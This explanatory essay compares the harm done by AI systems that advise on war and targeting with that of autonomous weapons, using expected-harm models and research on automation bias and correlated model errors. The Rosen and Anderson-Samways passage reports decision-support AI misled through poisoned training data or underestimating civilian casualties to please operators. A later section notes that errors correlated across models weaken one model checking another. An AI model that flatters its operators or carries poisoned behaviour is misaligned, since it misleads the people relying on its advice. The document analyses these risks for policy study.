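# Do AI systems that advise cause more harm than AI systems that act?

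## The claim that advice can be more dangerous than weapons

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people by acting on the world, or by misinforming someone who then acts. A driverless car can injure someone by running a red light, whereas a program that wrongly warns a government of an invasion does harm only if the government believes the warning. Some researchers argue that AI advice can be more dangerous than direct action, because it can influence senior decision-makers' choices, such as whether to go to war, that affect far more people than one faulty machine could. Public debate has mostly treated machines that can injure people directly as the greater danger.

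The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the target independently of the operator, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one in this mode, the system fires at the friendly aircraft.

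The other system is software that forecasts attacks. According to *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), Rhombus Power, a national-security consultancy, and Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested machine-learning tools for anticipating an adversary's aggression, including one for predicting Taliban attacks. A cabinet might receive a briefing from a tool like this that wrongly puts a high probability on an attack within days. The forecast alone would kill nobody. Ministers might ignore it, put forces on alert, or strike first at a country that had no plan to attack.

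Diplomats have spent far more effort on autonomous weapons than on AI that advises on the use of force. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that a week-long UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states were talking "for the 14th year". When Blanchard and Bruun surveyed the field in mid-2025, AI that advises on the use of force had no dedicated forum.

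In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson finds it unsurprising that ethical debate has centred on the risk that a malfunctioning weapon will kill civilians, surrendering soldiers, or its own side. But Simpson also thinks the attention paid to "killer robots" has kept other military uses of AI from proper scrutiny.

### Acting systems and advisory systems

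An *acting system*, such as a driverless car or a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, changes the physical world without a further human decision. An *advisory system* produces information, a forecast or a recommendation that a person must act on before anything happens.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The definition doesn't require AI, and some writers count landmines. People still choose to activate the weapon and decide in advance what types of target it should attack. Specialists describe the remaining human role in terms of a "loop". In Simpson's usage, a human is *in* the loop when the system needs explicit authorisation before it engages a target, and *on* the loop when a person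 monitors the system and can stop it. Humans are *off* the loop when the weapon needs neither authorisation nor monitoring.

An *AI decision-support system* uses AI to advise military, political or administrative decision-makers. Militaries have had decision-support software since the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate hand-built decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Machine learning replaced much of this manual work by having software extract patterns from large amounts of data. A system may flag relevant information, predict what an enemy will do, or recommend a course of action, and some do all three.

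*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a hypothetical example of a strike planned with one of these systems. Analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social-media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer must now weigh the larger risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make every decision in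 this example, but they choose from options the system generated.

The same hardware can either advise or act. A Patriot battery switches between the two when an operator changes its mode. Blanchard and Bruun describe a less visible change, in which an operator working at speed approves whatever the system recommends. They connect this to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. They write that, at the extreme, a decision-support system becomes a de facto autonomous weapon, although a person still formally authorises each strike.

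### Severity and expected harm

"More dangerous" can mean greater *severity* (how bad a harm is if it happens) or greater *expected harm* (severity multiplied by probability). If a system can go wrong in several ways, its expected harm is the sum of these products.

Severity and expected harm can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. In an invented example, a weapon has a 1-in-100 chance each year of wrongly killing ten people, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year. A forecasting tool has a one-in-a-million chance each year of leading a government into a mistaken war that kills 200,000 people, so its expected harm is 0.2 deaths a year, twice the weapon's. If the war were ten times less likely, it would be just as severe, but the tool's expected harm would fall to 0.02 deaths a year, a fifth of the weapon's.

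The worst outcome of bad advice is clearly worse than the worst outcome of one bad missile launch, but expected harm also depends on how likely each outcome is. Which kind of system ranks as more harmful can depend on whether a very rare event has a probability of one in a million or one in ten million, and governments go to war too rarely for anyone to estimate such a probability from the historical record. Most writers who want more attention for advisory systems describe what such systems could do without estimating how likely it is.

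### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, and Steven Miller, who directs the international security programme at Harvard's Belfer Center, have done the most to draw attention to the claim. They credit a few earlier works, including a 2019 article by Deeks, Lubell and Murray on machine learning and the use of force by states. Their own project began with *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), which described the arrival of AI in decisions to wage war as inevitable, probably near and "highly consequential". The 2026 article calls for scholars to shift their focus "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

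The argument begins with a worry that observers of AI in combat already have, that people defer to machine output and stop exercising their own judgement. Erskine and Miller see every reason to expect the same deference among leaders who are deciding whether to fight, "with the potential for even greater resulting harm". They expect chatbots to make it worse, because fluent text gives users the impression that the machine reasons and seeks the truth. Nobody thinks of a program that summarises threats for a cabinet as part of a "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in a strike, although its output could help to bring about a war with many strikes.

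Erskine and Miller concede that the prospect "remains speculative". Their case for taking it seriously now rests on the spread of AI through other kinds of decision, pressure to keep up with rivals, and commercial deals. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply models for American defence and national-security work, and some of the announcements promised help with planning and high-level decisions. These agreements are decent evidence that such tools will reach senior officials, but they do not show how often the tools will be wrong, or how often officials will follow wrong advice. Not all contributors to the special issue that Erskine and Miller introduce share their unease. Vold, for example, suggests that decision support could improve strategic reasoning by offsetting human weaknesses such as fatigue.

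Erskine and Miller's dividing line also differs somewhat from the line between advice and action. It separates decisions by level, meaning how much they govern, and a machine can advise or act at any level. Their war-room includes automated self-defence, for instance underwater drones whose encounters escalate into a conflict that no leader chose. Their battlefield includes the advisory software that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza.

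Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, agree that AI for high-level decisions on war has had comparatively little attention, and use a comparison with cryptography to explain why its errors may stay hidden. A navy whose cipher has failed can find out, because the enemy reads its messages and acts on them. But a government that launches a pre-emptive strike because software has interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack can almost never learn whether the attack would have come. Mistaken advice could therefore do great damage without anyone tracing it to the advice, but for the same reason a sceptic can fairly ask how anyone would show that it had.

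Matthias Klaus, a specialist in AI ethics and risk analysis, makes the claim most directly in *Transcending weapon systems*, a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Klaus writes that decision-support systems "could have an even bigger impact" than autonomous weapons because they could shape decisions about how to employ both autonomous weapons and human soldiers, and concludes that they deserve at least as much scrutiny. The reasoning is that a system that influences how every weapon is used contributes to what every weapon does. How much it contributes depends on what commanders would have decided without it, which Klaus does not try to estimate. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, has given a related warning on the same blog about militaries hastily adopting AI to gather intelligence and select targets.

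Simpson makes a weaker claim, that other military uses of AI may pose "equally severe" ethical challenges, and supports it with the example of AlphaGo. In 2016 this Go-playing program made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a blunder or could not explain. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen it one time in 10,000, but it proved decisive. Simpson expects military decision support to produce similar recommendations, and expects much of its advantage to come from them. On this argument, human review is weakest where the advice is potentially most valuable, because a commander who rejects whatever looks wrong loses that advantage, and one who accepts such recommendations no longer relies on the judgement that was supposed to catch the bad ones.

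Rosen and Anderson-Samways call decision support a "neglected" source of risk, but they never say that it is worse than autonomous weapons. They object that policymakers have left it outside the scope of Directive 3000.09 on the "flawed presumption" that a system which only shapes a decision preserves human judgement. In their view, the software has already narrowed the options before a human considers them. It could also mislead its operators if an adversary corrupted the training data, or it might underestimate civilian casualties because the operators would prefer a low estimate. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider their effect on real operations plausible, not established.

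Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), offer the most systematic comparison, and they do not rank either kind of system above the other. They find that the two share technical weaknesses, such as opacity and dependence on good data, but differ in how an error leads to harm. When an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. Militaries can use decision support at more stages, from selecting targets to assessing damage, while an autonomous weapon operates only during the attack. The comparison covers only targeting, not advice on whether to go to war. Even within targeting, Blanchard and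 Bruun judged in 2025 that meaningful AI support for setting overarching goals was probably still more an aspiration than a reality.

The harm a system causes also depends on how much militaries use it. For the book *AI, Automation, and War*, the sociologist Anthony King interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military-technology sectors. According to Jacobin's review, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), King concludes that both fears and hopes of full autonomy are misplaced, and that the real change is in tools for planning, targeting and cyber operations. Activists at the Geneva talks similarly said that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but not yet in large numbers. Advisory systems therefore have more opportunities to do harm today, but this doesn't show how much harm results from each opportunity, and the balance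 would change if autonomous weapons spread.

Wood and colleagues would object to comparing "advice" with "weapons" in general. They argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and that debates should specify the system and its use. A tool that sorts satellite images and a tool that nominates people for attack are both decision support, but they probably do not pose the same danger.

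People who consider autonomous weapons the greater danger can reply that a person can question or reject advice before it leads to harm, whereas an activated autonomous weapon strikes its target without further human approval. The claim that advice can be more dangerous therefore depends on whether people act on wrong advice often enough, and with bad enough results that they would otherwise have avoided, to outweigh the harm from these weapons.

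## Three meanings of position in a decision chain

The case for worrying about advisory systems is that they sit upstream of weapons. A forecast or target list comes before the shot, and much of what follows depends on it. But "upstream" can mean three things, which writers on AI advice do not always separate. A system may handle an earlier *stage* of a decision by gathering information, analysing it or recommending an option for someone else to carry out. It may inform a decision at a higher *level*, one that governs a whole campaign or settles whether to fight at all. Or it may have a wide *reach*, because its output affects many separate decisions or people. A program that briefs a cabinet on the risk of invasion is upstream of a missile in stage and level. A program that scores every adult in a city as a possible militant is upstream in stage and reach, although each score concerns only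 one person.

### Stage

The usual way of dividing a decision into stages comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. Its framework has four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In an air-defence battery, for example, the radar detects an object, and software works out from its speed and course that it is probably a missile. A person or a program then chooses to engage it with a particular launcher, and the launcher fires.

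Designers can automate each stage separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. (Parasuraman and colleagues call this degree a "level" of automation, which is unrelated to the level of a decision.) *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. THAAD automates the first three stages heavily but leaves a human in control of the fourth. That makes it an advisory system, although the software has already found the missile, classified it and picked a response by the time the operator has to decide.

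Advisory systems can therefore cover one to three stages, and a wrong recommendation may do more damage than wrong information. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between units. Other versions ranked the pairings, gave the top three, or named the best. When the software was wrong, people's accuracy fell drastically if it had made a recommendation, but not if it had only supplied information. An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern.

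Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain this by saying that people who receive only information still have to judge the options themselves and can still see the raw data. The explanation may not apply to senior officials. A minister who reads a one-page summary of satellite and signals intelligence has no raw data to look at, so a tool that only informs could mislead the minister about as badly as one that recommends.

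The four stages describe a single decision, whereas a military attack involves many. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into a targeting cycle with four phases:

1. Commanders set the overarching goals.
2. Planners identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces carry out the mission, which includes finding and attacking the target.
4. Analysts assess the result.

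In practice the phases overlap, and planners can return from a later phase to an earlier one. Forces attack only in phase 3, but the decision to attack can originate in any of the first three phases.

The stages recur within each phase. An autonomous weapon runs through all four during phase 3, when its sensors detect an object, its software compares the object with a stored target profile, and the weapon selects and strikes it. People have already decided in general terms what to attack, and the weapon applies that decision to a particular object. Decision support can perform the first three stages in any phase. In phase 2, software might nominate someone for attack because their daily movements resemble those of known suspects, or help planners choose a munition. In phase 3 it can track a target or tell a commander which weapons are available, and in phase 4 it can estimate the damage.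 Blanchard and Bruun found little real AI support in phase 1 in 2025, although they add that AI used in strategic wargames could indirectly influence a campaign's goals.

People make several more decisions between phase 2 and firing, which gives them more chances to catch a mistake made in phase 2. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on AI output early in the cycle can make it harder to see how the decision to use force came about.

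### When an adviser becomes an actor

A simple test of whether a system advises or acts is what happens if the people in charge of it do nothing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, draws almost the same distinction between the Patriot's two modes. Hawley writes that the battery holds its fire in manual mode unless an operator authorises the shot, and fires in automatic mode unless an operator stops it.

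The army has chosen the mode based on what it expected to shoot at. According to Hawley, the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would be hostile and a high tolerance for mistakes made sense. The Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, and when the army first fielded it in 1984, units were under guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed when the army began using the Patriot against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part directly in each engagement.

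The mode switch alone also doesn't determine whether a battery fires if nobody intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after a Patriot had shot down a British jet, commanders who wanted a second look before firing left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire unless someone acted. Then a false missile track appeared, and an officer ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready. The officer only meant to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. A Patriot missile launched and destroyed a US Navy jet.

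Some drones can change category in flight. Wood and colleagues describe a module from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones that lets a drone keep targeting after it loses contact with its operator. Whether the drone completes an attack by itself can therefore depend on whether the enemy jams the signal.

A recommender whose operators approve everything is harder to classify. Under the do-nothing test it is an adviser, because no strike happens until somebody approves it. Blanchard and Bruun nevertheless count it as a de facto autonomous weapon. They blame speed as well as automation bias, since faster recommendations leave less time to check each one or to wait for better information about the target. Hawley similarly describes the Patriot as "a de facto fully automated system" when its crew is badly trained. Officials insisted that the system was under "positive human control", but in Hawley's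 experience this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

It seems better to still call such a recommender an adviser, and to say that its *uptake*, the probability that people act on its output when the output is wrong, is close to one. Its errors would then do about as much harm as those of a weapon that fired by itself, but the remedies differ. For autonomous weapons, Blanchard and Bruun list safeguards such as limits on target types and on the area and duration of an operation, and a switch that lets a supervisor stop the weapon. They say safeguards for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. An army could make its operators' approval meaningful by giving them more time and better training, without changing the software.

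Connecting a recommender to a weapon leaves less work between its output and a strike. Blanchard and Bruun report that some experimental programmes connect decision support to fire-control systems, so that the software automatically cues a weapon for its user. The system still only advises if the user has to authorise the shot, but if the army drops that requirement, the same software becomes part of an autonomous weapon. Commercial products are also blurring the boundary between advising and acting. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision support to exclude physical control, such as guiding a missile or steering a swarm of drones. Yet it describes demonstrations of language-model products that analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and also send commands directly to uncrewed vehicles.

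Whether a system advises or acts therefore depends on its software and its setting, including who must approve its output, how much time they have, and what equipment it controls. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a fixed division into two categories may not work, and suggest that policymakers look instead at how the split of tasks between people and machines changes over the targeting cycle.

### Level and reach

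Wood and colleagues point out that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make the same mistake. Suppose image-recognition software mistakes a row of parked lorries for missile launchers. In an intelligence report, this adds a false entry that an analyst may later correct, but on a target list it could get the drivers killed. They attribute the difference entirely to the significance of the output. They consider target nomination much more fraught, partly because it allows people to hand over the choice of whom to kill.

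That is probably right if both tools serve the same field commander. But if the intelligence report goes to a head of government who is considering a pre-emptive strike, the false entry about missile launchers could matter far more than one wrong line on a target list. The software makes the same mistake and the report still only provides information, but the decision is made at a higher level.

A *tactical* decision governs one engagement, an *operational* decision governs a campaign, and a *strategic* decision settles whether to fight at all. Leaders have long sought help with strategic decisions. Probasco and colleagues recall that King Croesus consulted an oracle before going to war with Persia. The oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire, and he ended up destroying his own. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commanders today are especially interested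 in AI for the operational level, where they must combine a lot of information quickly.

A higher level can also make an error more likely. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land relies on well-understood physics and direct measurement. Predicting whether a neighbouring state will attack means predicting human choices, for which CSET says there are neither accurate models nor directly observed data. Probasco and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where predictions are reliable only about a week ahead despite long records, good instruments and known physical laws.

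*Reach* is the number of separate decisions that use a system's output, or the number of people whose cases those decisions settle. Counting everyone who suffers the consequences would confuse reach with level, because any tool that contributed to a war would then have an enormous reach. A forecast that a cabinet uses for one strategic decision has a reach of one. Software that ranks thousands of people as possible targets has a reach of thousands, although each decision is tactical. Speed also increases reach, because a headquarters that gets its recommendations faster can order more attacks in the same period.

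AI systems that act can also have a wide reach. A fleet of driverless cars running the same software makes a vast number of small decisions, and a fault in that software could affect any of them.

Stage and level can also vary independently, as these examples show:

| | Tactical level | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|
| **Advises** | A target-identification aid that marks a vehicle in a drone's video as a probable tank | A war-warning model that estimates the probability that a neighbour is preparing to attack |
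| **Acts** | An autonomous interceptor that fires at an incoming missile unless someone stops it | A hypothetical automatic retaliation system that launches a counter-attack when its sensors report a strike |

Probasco and colleagues include both advisory examples, artillery target selection and early warning of preparations for war, among the tasks that governments and companies have proposed for AI. The two tasks have little in common except that a person makes the final decision.

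Researchers more often sort military AI by how lethal it is and how much it does without a human. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six uses of military AI that varied in both. Respondents supported non-lethal uses more than lethal ones, and support fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

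This arrangement suits a study of attitudes to machines that kill, but it does not distinguish systems by level or reach. Advice on one artillery shot and advice on a bombing campaign would both count as lethal decision support. A war-warning model might count as non-lethal, because Jungherr and colleagues define lethality by whether a system is directly involved in decisions that can cause physical harm or death.

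Comparing an advisory system with an acting one is more informative when both are at the same level. People who call advice more dangerous than weapons tend to compare something like the war-warning model with something like the interceptor. These differ in both stage and level, so the comparison cannot show which difference makes the model more dangerous. If the war-warning model and the automatic retaliation system both classify a sensor fault as an attack, the retaliation system launches, whereas the model produces a warning that ministers may disbelieve. Likewise, at the tactical level, a soldier can look again at the vehicle that the identification aid has marked as a tank.

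If two systems have the same level and reach and make the same errors, the one that acts should therefore do at least as much harm through those errors as the one that advises. People may add mistakes of their own, for instance by rejecting a correct warning. Being at an earlier stage, if anything, makes the adviser less dangerous, so the argument that advice is more dangerous has to rest mainly on level and reach. Advisers can inform decisions about whole campaigns and wars, which people rarely leave to a machine, and one adviser can inform far more decisions than a single weapon carries out.

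## Comparing the expected harm of an adviser and an actor

Splitting expected harm into factors puts an adviser and an actor on the same scale. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three quantities: how often something sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. They tested the method mostly on AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it also suits wrong targets and false warnings. For an adviser the middle quantity needs a finer division, because a mistake in its output does harm only if somebody acts on it and would not have done the same thing anyway. The result is a product of five factors:

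expected harm = n × e × u × c × h

- n is the number of decisions a year that the system makes or informs.
- e is the error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- u is uptake, the probability that people act on an output when it is wrong.
- c is counterfactual influence, the probability that a harmful decision, taken on wrong advice, would not have been taken without it.
- h is the average harm of one wrong action.

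Analysts might follow 90% of a system's recommendations overall but only 60% of the wrong ones, because some mistakes are obvious. In that case u is 0.6. For an acting system that nobody can override, u and c are both 1, since the system's error is the harmful decision. If a supervisor can stop the system, u is the share of its mistakes the supervisor fails to stop.

The formula covers harm from acting on a wrong output. The harm done when a warning system misses an attack would need a separate calculation.

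### Four illustrative systems

All the numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Harm is in deaths.

| System | n | e | u | c | h | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Target adviser | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Strategic adviser | 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Automatic strategic responder | 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

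The actor does more harm than an adviser at the same level. The weapon and the target adviser make the same number of mistakes, but analysts catch 40% of the adviser's. Human judgement makes a much bigger difference at the strategic level. Ministers disregard 80% of wrong warnings, and in 90% of the cases where they do go to war on a wrong warning, they would have gone to war without it. Together, these two factors reduce the expected deaths from wrong warnings from 10,000 a year to 200.

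The strategic adviser's expected harm is still four times the weapon's. The adviser informs 1/500 as many decisions, and only 2% of its errors change what the government does, which together make its expected harm 25,000 times smaller. But it is five times as likely to err on each decision, and a mistaken war kills 20,000 times as many people as a mistaken strike, which together make its expected harm 100,000 times larger. Advice at a higher level can therefore be more harmful despite the human check, although the two systems would be equally harmful if the army used the weapon 4,000 times a year instead of 1,000.

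The responder's figure amounts to one mistaken war every ten years, which no government would knowingly accept. Because nobody reviews the responder's output, its designers would presumably make it far more cautious than an adviser. They would have to cut its error rate from 5% to 0.1% to match the adviser's 200 deaths a year. The designers of an adviser may tolerate more false alarms because they expect people to catch them, so the error rate can depend on whether a system advises or acts.

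Whether the strategic adviser's expected harm exceeds the weapon's depends heavily on c, the share of wars ministers start on a wrong warning that would not have happened without that warning. With the other numbers unchanged, the adviser's expected harm is 2,000 × c deaths, which equals the weapon's 50 deaths when c is 0.025, or one in 40. The adviser is therefore the more dangerous system if c is one in ten, but not if it is one in 100.

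For the target adviser, speed matters more. If the software lets a headquarters attack three times as many targets, n rises to 3,000 and expected deaths rise to 90, well above the weapon's 50. This happens even though the software is no less accurate and the analysts are no more credulous. Faster work would probably also leave less time to check each target. If that raised uptake from 0.6 to 0.9, expected deaths would rise to 135.

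### Gross and net harm

These figures measure *gross* harm, which counts the damage from a system's mistakes but not the damage it prevents. *Net* harm subtracts the harm that would have happened without the system. Murray and colleagues make this comparison by first estimating a baseline risk without AI and then estimating what AI adds.

Suppose human analysts working alone choose a wrong target 2% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions they cause 1,000 × 0.02 × 5 = 100 deaths. The target adviser causes 30, so it saves 70 lives a year, provided that analysts who use it make no further mistakes. The autonomous weapon causes 50, so it would also be an improvement on analysts working alone.

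Gross and net harm can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. In a hypothetical case, the weapon replaces tired gun crews who err 2% of the time, while the target adviser goes to a careful intelligence cell whose analysts err 0.5% of the time and cause 25 deaths. The weapon has the higher gross harm, with 50 deaths against the adviser's 30. But the weapon saves 50 lives compared with the crews, whereas using the adviser results in five more deaths than the analysts would have caused alone.

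An adviser that speeds up targeting can also cause more deaths overall, even if it makes each strike less likely to hit the wrong target. If analysts alone err 1% of the time, they cause 50 deaths over 1,000 targets. The adviser would reduce that to 30 at the same pace. But if it raised the number of targets to 3,000, it would cause 90 deaths, 40 more than the analysts alone.

For the strategic adviser, the baseline includes wars that good warnings would prevent. If the tool averted one war of 100,000 deaths every 400 years, it would save an average of 250 lives a year, more than the 200 deaths it causes. Vold's suggestion that decision support could improve strategic reasoning implies that such a benefit is possible, but the benefit is no easier to estimate than the harm.

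A system that prevents more harm than it causes may still be unacceptable, because the people it harms may not be those it saves. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that narrows an expert's options to a shortlist and requires the expert to choose from it. This can raise average accuracy by removing tempting wrong answers. But it does harm whenever the shortlist leaves out a right answer that the expert would have chosen alone. Using human predictions from two earlier experiments, they found that the settings with the best average accuracy were not the ones that did the least harm of this kind.

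In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) used data from a drug trial to compare ways of choosing a dose. Picking the dose with the best average effect led to needlessly harmful doses. A method that counted harm separately found doses that worked as well and did much less harm. Gross harm is therefore worth reporting even for a system with a good net record, since it may reveal damage that a better design could avoid.

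### Shared error

Expected harm also doesn't show whether mistakes come singly or all at once. If each target on a list of 1,000 has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the list will contain ten bad targets on average, and fewer than one such list in a million will contain more than 30. If there is instead a 1% chance that a single fault, such as a corrupted database, makes every target wrong, and the list is otherwise perfect, the average is still ten, but 99 lists in 100 will contain no bad targets and the other will contain 1,000.

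The formula gives both lists the same expected harm, but the chance of more than 100 bad targets is practically zero with independent errors and 1% with the shared fault. This difference matters to anyone who wants to limit the worst outcomes, as regulators of dangerous industries often do. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues likewise design their method to estimate the probability that a year's damage exceeds a given sum.

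But a shared fault may be easier to notice than ten scattered mistakes, which might never attract attention. If every strike hits the wrong place, commanders might stop after the first 50, which would lower the average from ten bad strikes per list to 0.5. This depends on commanders learning the results quickly, which is less likely when the software defines a militant wrongly than when it puts targets in empty fields.

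Reliability engineers call the simultaneous failure of several parts for one reason a *common-cause failure*. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, asks analysts to identify groups of components with a high potential for it, usually because they share a manufacturer, maintenance or environment. If ten backup pumps each have a 1% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10^20. If one in 100 of each pump's failures comes from a cause that disables every pump, the chance rises to about one in 10,000.

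Using a second AI model to check the first runs into the same difficulty. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their individual error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. If the worse model made every error the better one made, it would catch none of them, and the rate would be 5%. At a correlation of 0.26, the rate would be about 2.2%.

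That correlation is the average Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. Within a family, the average was 0.36. But pairing models from different families barely reduced the rate of shared mistakes, from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the rate rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared mistakes, so lowering it by this much reduced the rate by roughly one percentage point. The rate varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%.

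Other researchers have found similar overlap in models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong agreed on the wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models answered correctly.

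A large panel of models can therefore provide little independent evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models grading the same material were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that if every model fails on the same questions, no method of choosing among their answers can get those questions right. The share of such questions was close to zero on multiple-choice tests, but not on open-ended mathematics and coding, where a calculation based on pairs of models underestimated it by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

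None of these experiments involved war warnings, but they suggest how a shared error could also raise uptake. If three allied governments each used a different model, and all three models misread the same exercise as preparation for an attack, ministers would probably take the agreement as confirmation. But if the models were trained on overlapping data and given the same satellite images, their agreement might be little stronger as evidence than one model's warning.

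### Many institutions relying on one model

Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can cause harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next candidate on the same list, without the independent judgement a separate evaluation would have provided. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, there are algorithms that each firm would rationally choose over its human evaluator, even though the two firms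 together would make better hires if both used their human evaluators.

Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human decision-makers also make correlated errors, for instance by overrating attractive job candidates. They add that a shared system could combine many algorithms, which did better than using separate algorithms in their hiring simulations. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on losses in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that these losses do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

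These results are reassuring about hiring, but they carry over poorly to target selection. When the number of jobs is fixed, a candidate whom the algorithm wrongly rejects leaves a job for someone else, so a shared algorithm does not put more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture could exclude more people where the number of people chosen is not fixed, as with film awards that could all go to the same actor. There is also no fixed number of people whom a targeting system can wrongly mark as militants. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, where mistakes can also accumulate, to future work.

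Financial markets illustrate both the benefit and the danger of relying on similar models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, start from a statistical result. Let σ² be the variance of each agent's behaviour that is not a response to the true state of the market, and ρ the average correlation between agents. The variance of the average over N agents is

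(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. For the seven language models tested, the second term was about half the variance of a single model.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with language models as traders. When the models had accurate information about an asset's value, adding more of them kept the price closer to that value. When every model also received commentary claiming that the valuation was 25–30% too high, adding more models moved the price further from it. With this commentary, a market of only language models had pricing errors five to seven times as large as those in a market of random traders.

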